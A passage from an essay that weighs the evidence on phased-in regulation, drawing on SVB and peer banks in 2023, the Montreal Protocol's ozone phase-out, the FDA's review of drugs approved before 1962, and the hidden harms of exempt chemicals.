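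A study of SVB alone would make the relaxed rules look more dangerous than a study of every bank in its lightly regulated category. Huntington, KeyCorp and Regions were in the same category and survived 2023. The broader study would have to allow for the emergency support that regulators gave the banking system in March of that year.

Some phased rules have also worked well. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, rich countries stopped producing most halons and chlorofluorocarbons, the most damaging chemicals, by 1996. They had until 2020 to largely phase out the less damaging substitutes, and poorer countries got longer for both. The ozone layer is now recovering. Exemptions for older products can also be temporary. After a 1962 law required drugs to be effective as well as safe, the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products it had approved under the earlier standard and judged nearly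 a third of them ineffective, though the review took more than twenty years.

The list has no examples of strict rules that applied to everything at once, so it can't show whether they would have worked better. They might have caused shortages, or legislators might never have passed them. In 1970, Congress might have had to choose between a Clean Air Act that exempted old plants and a much weaker one.

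There is also a bias in the other direction, because some harm is as hard to notice as a hiring tool's mistakes. Illness from an untested chemical may appear decades later and have other possible causes. Nobody knows how much harm the 62,000 exempt chemicals did, because no one was required to investigate most of them.
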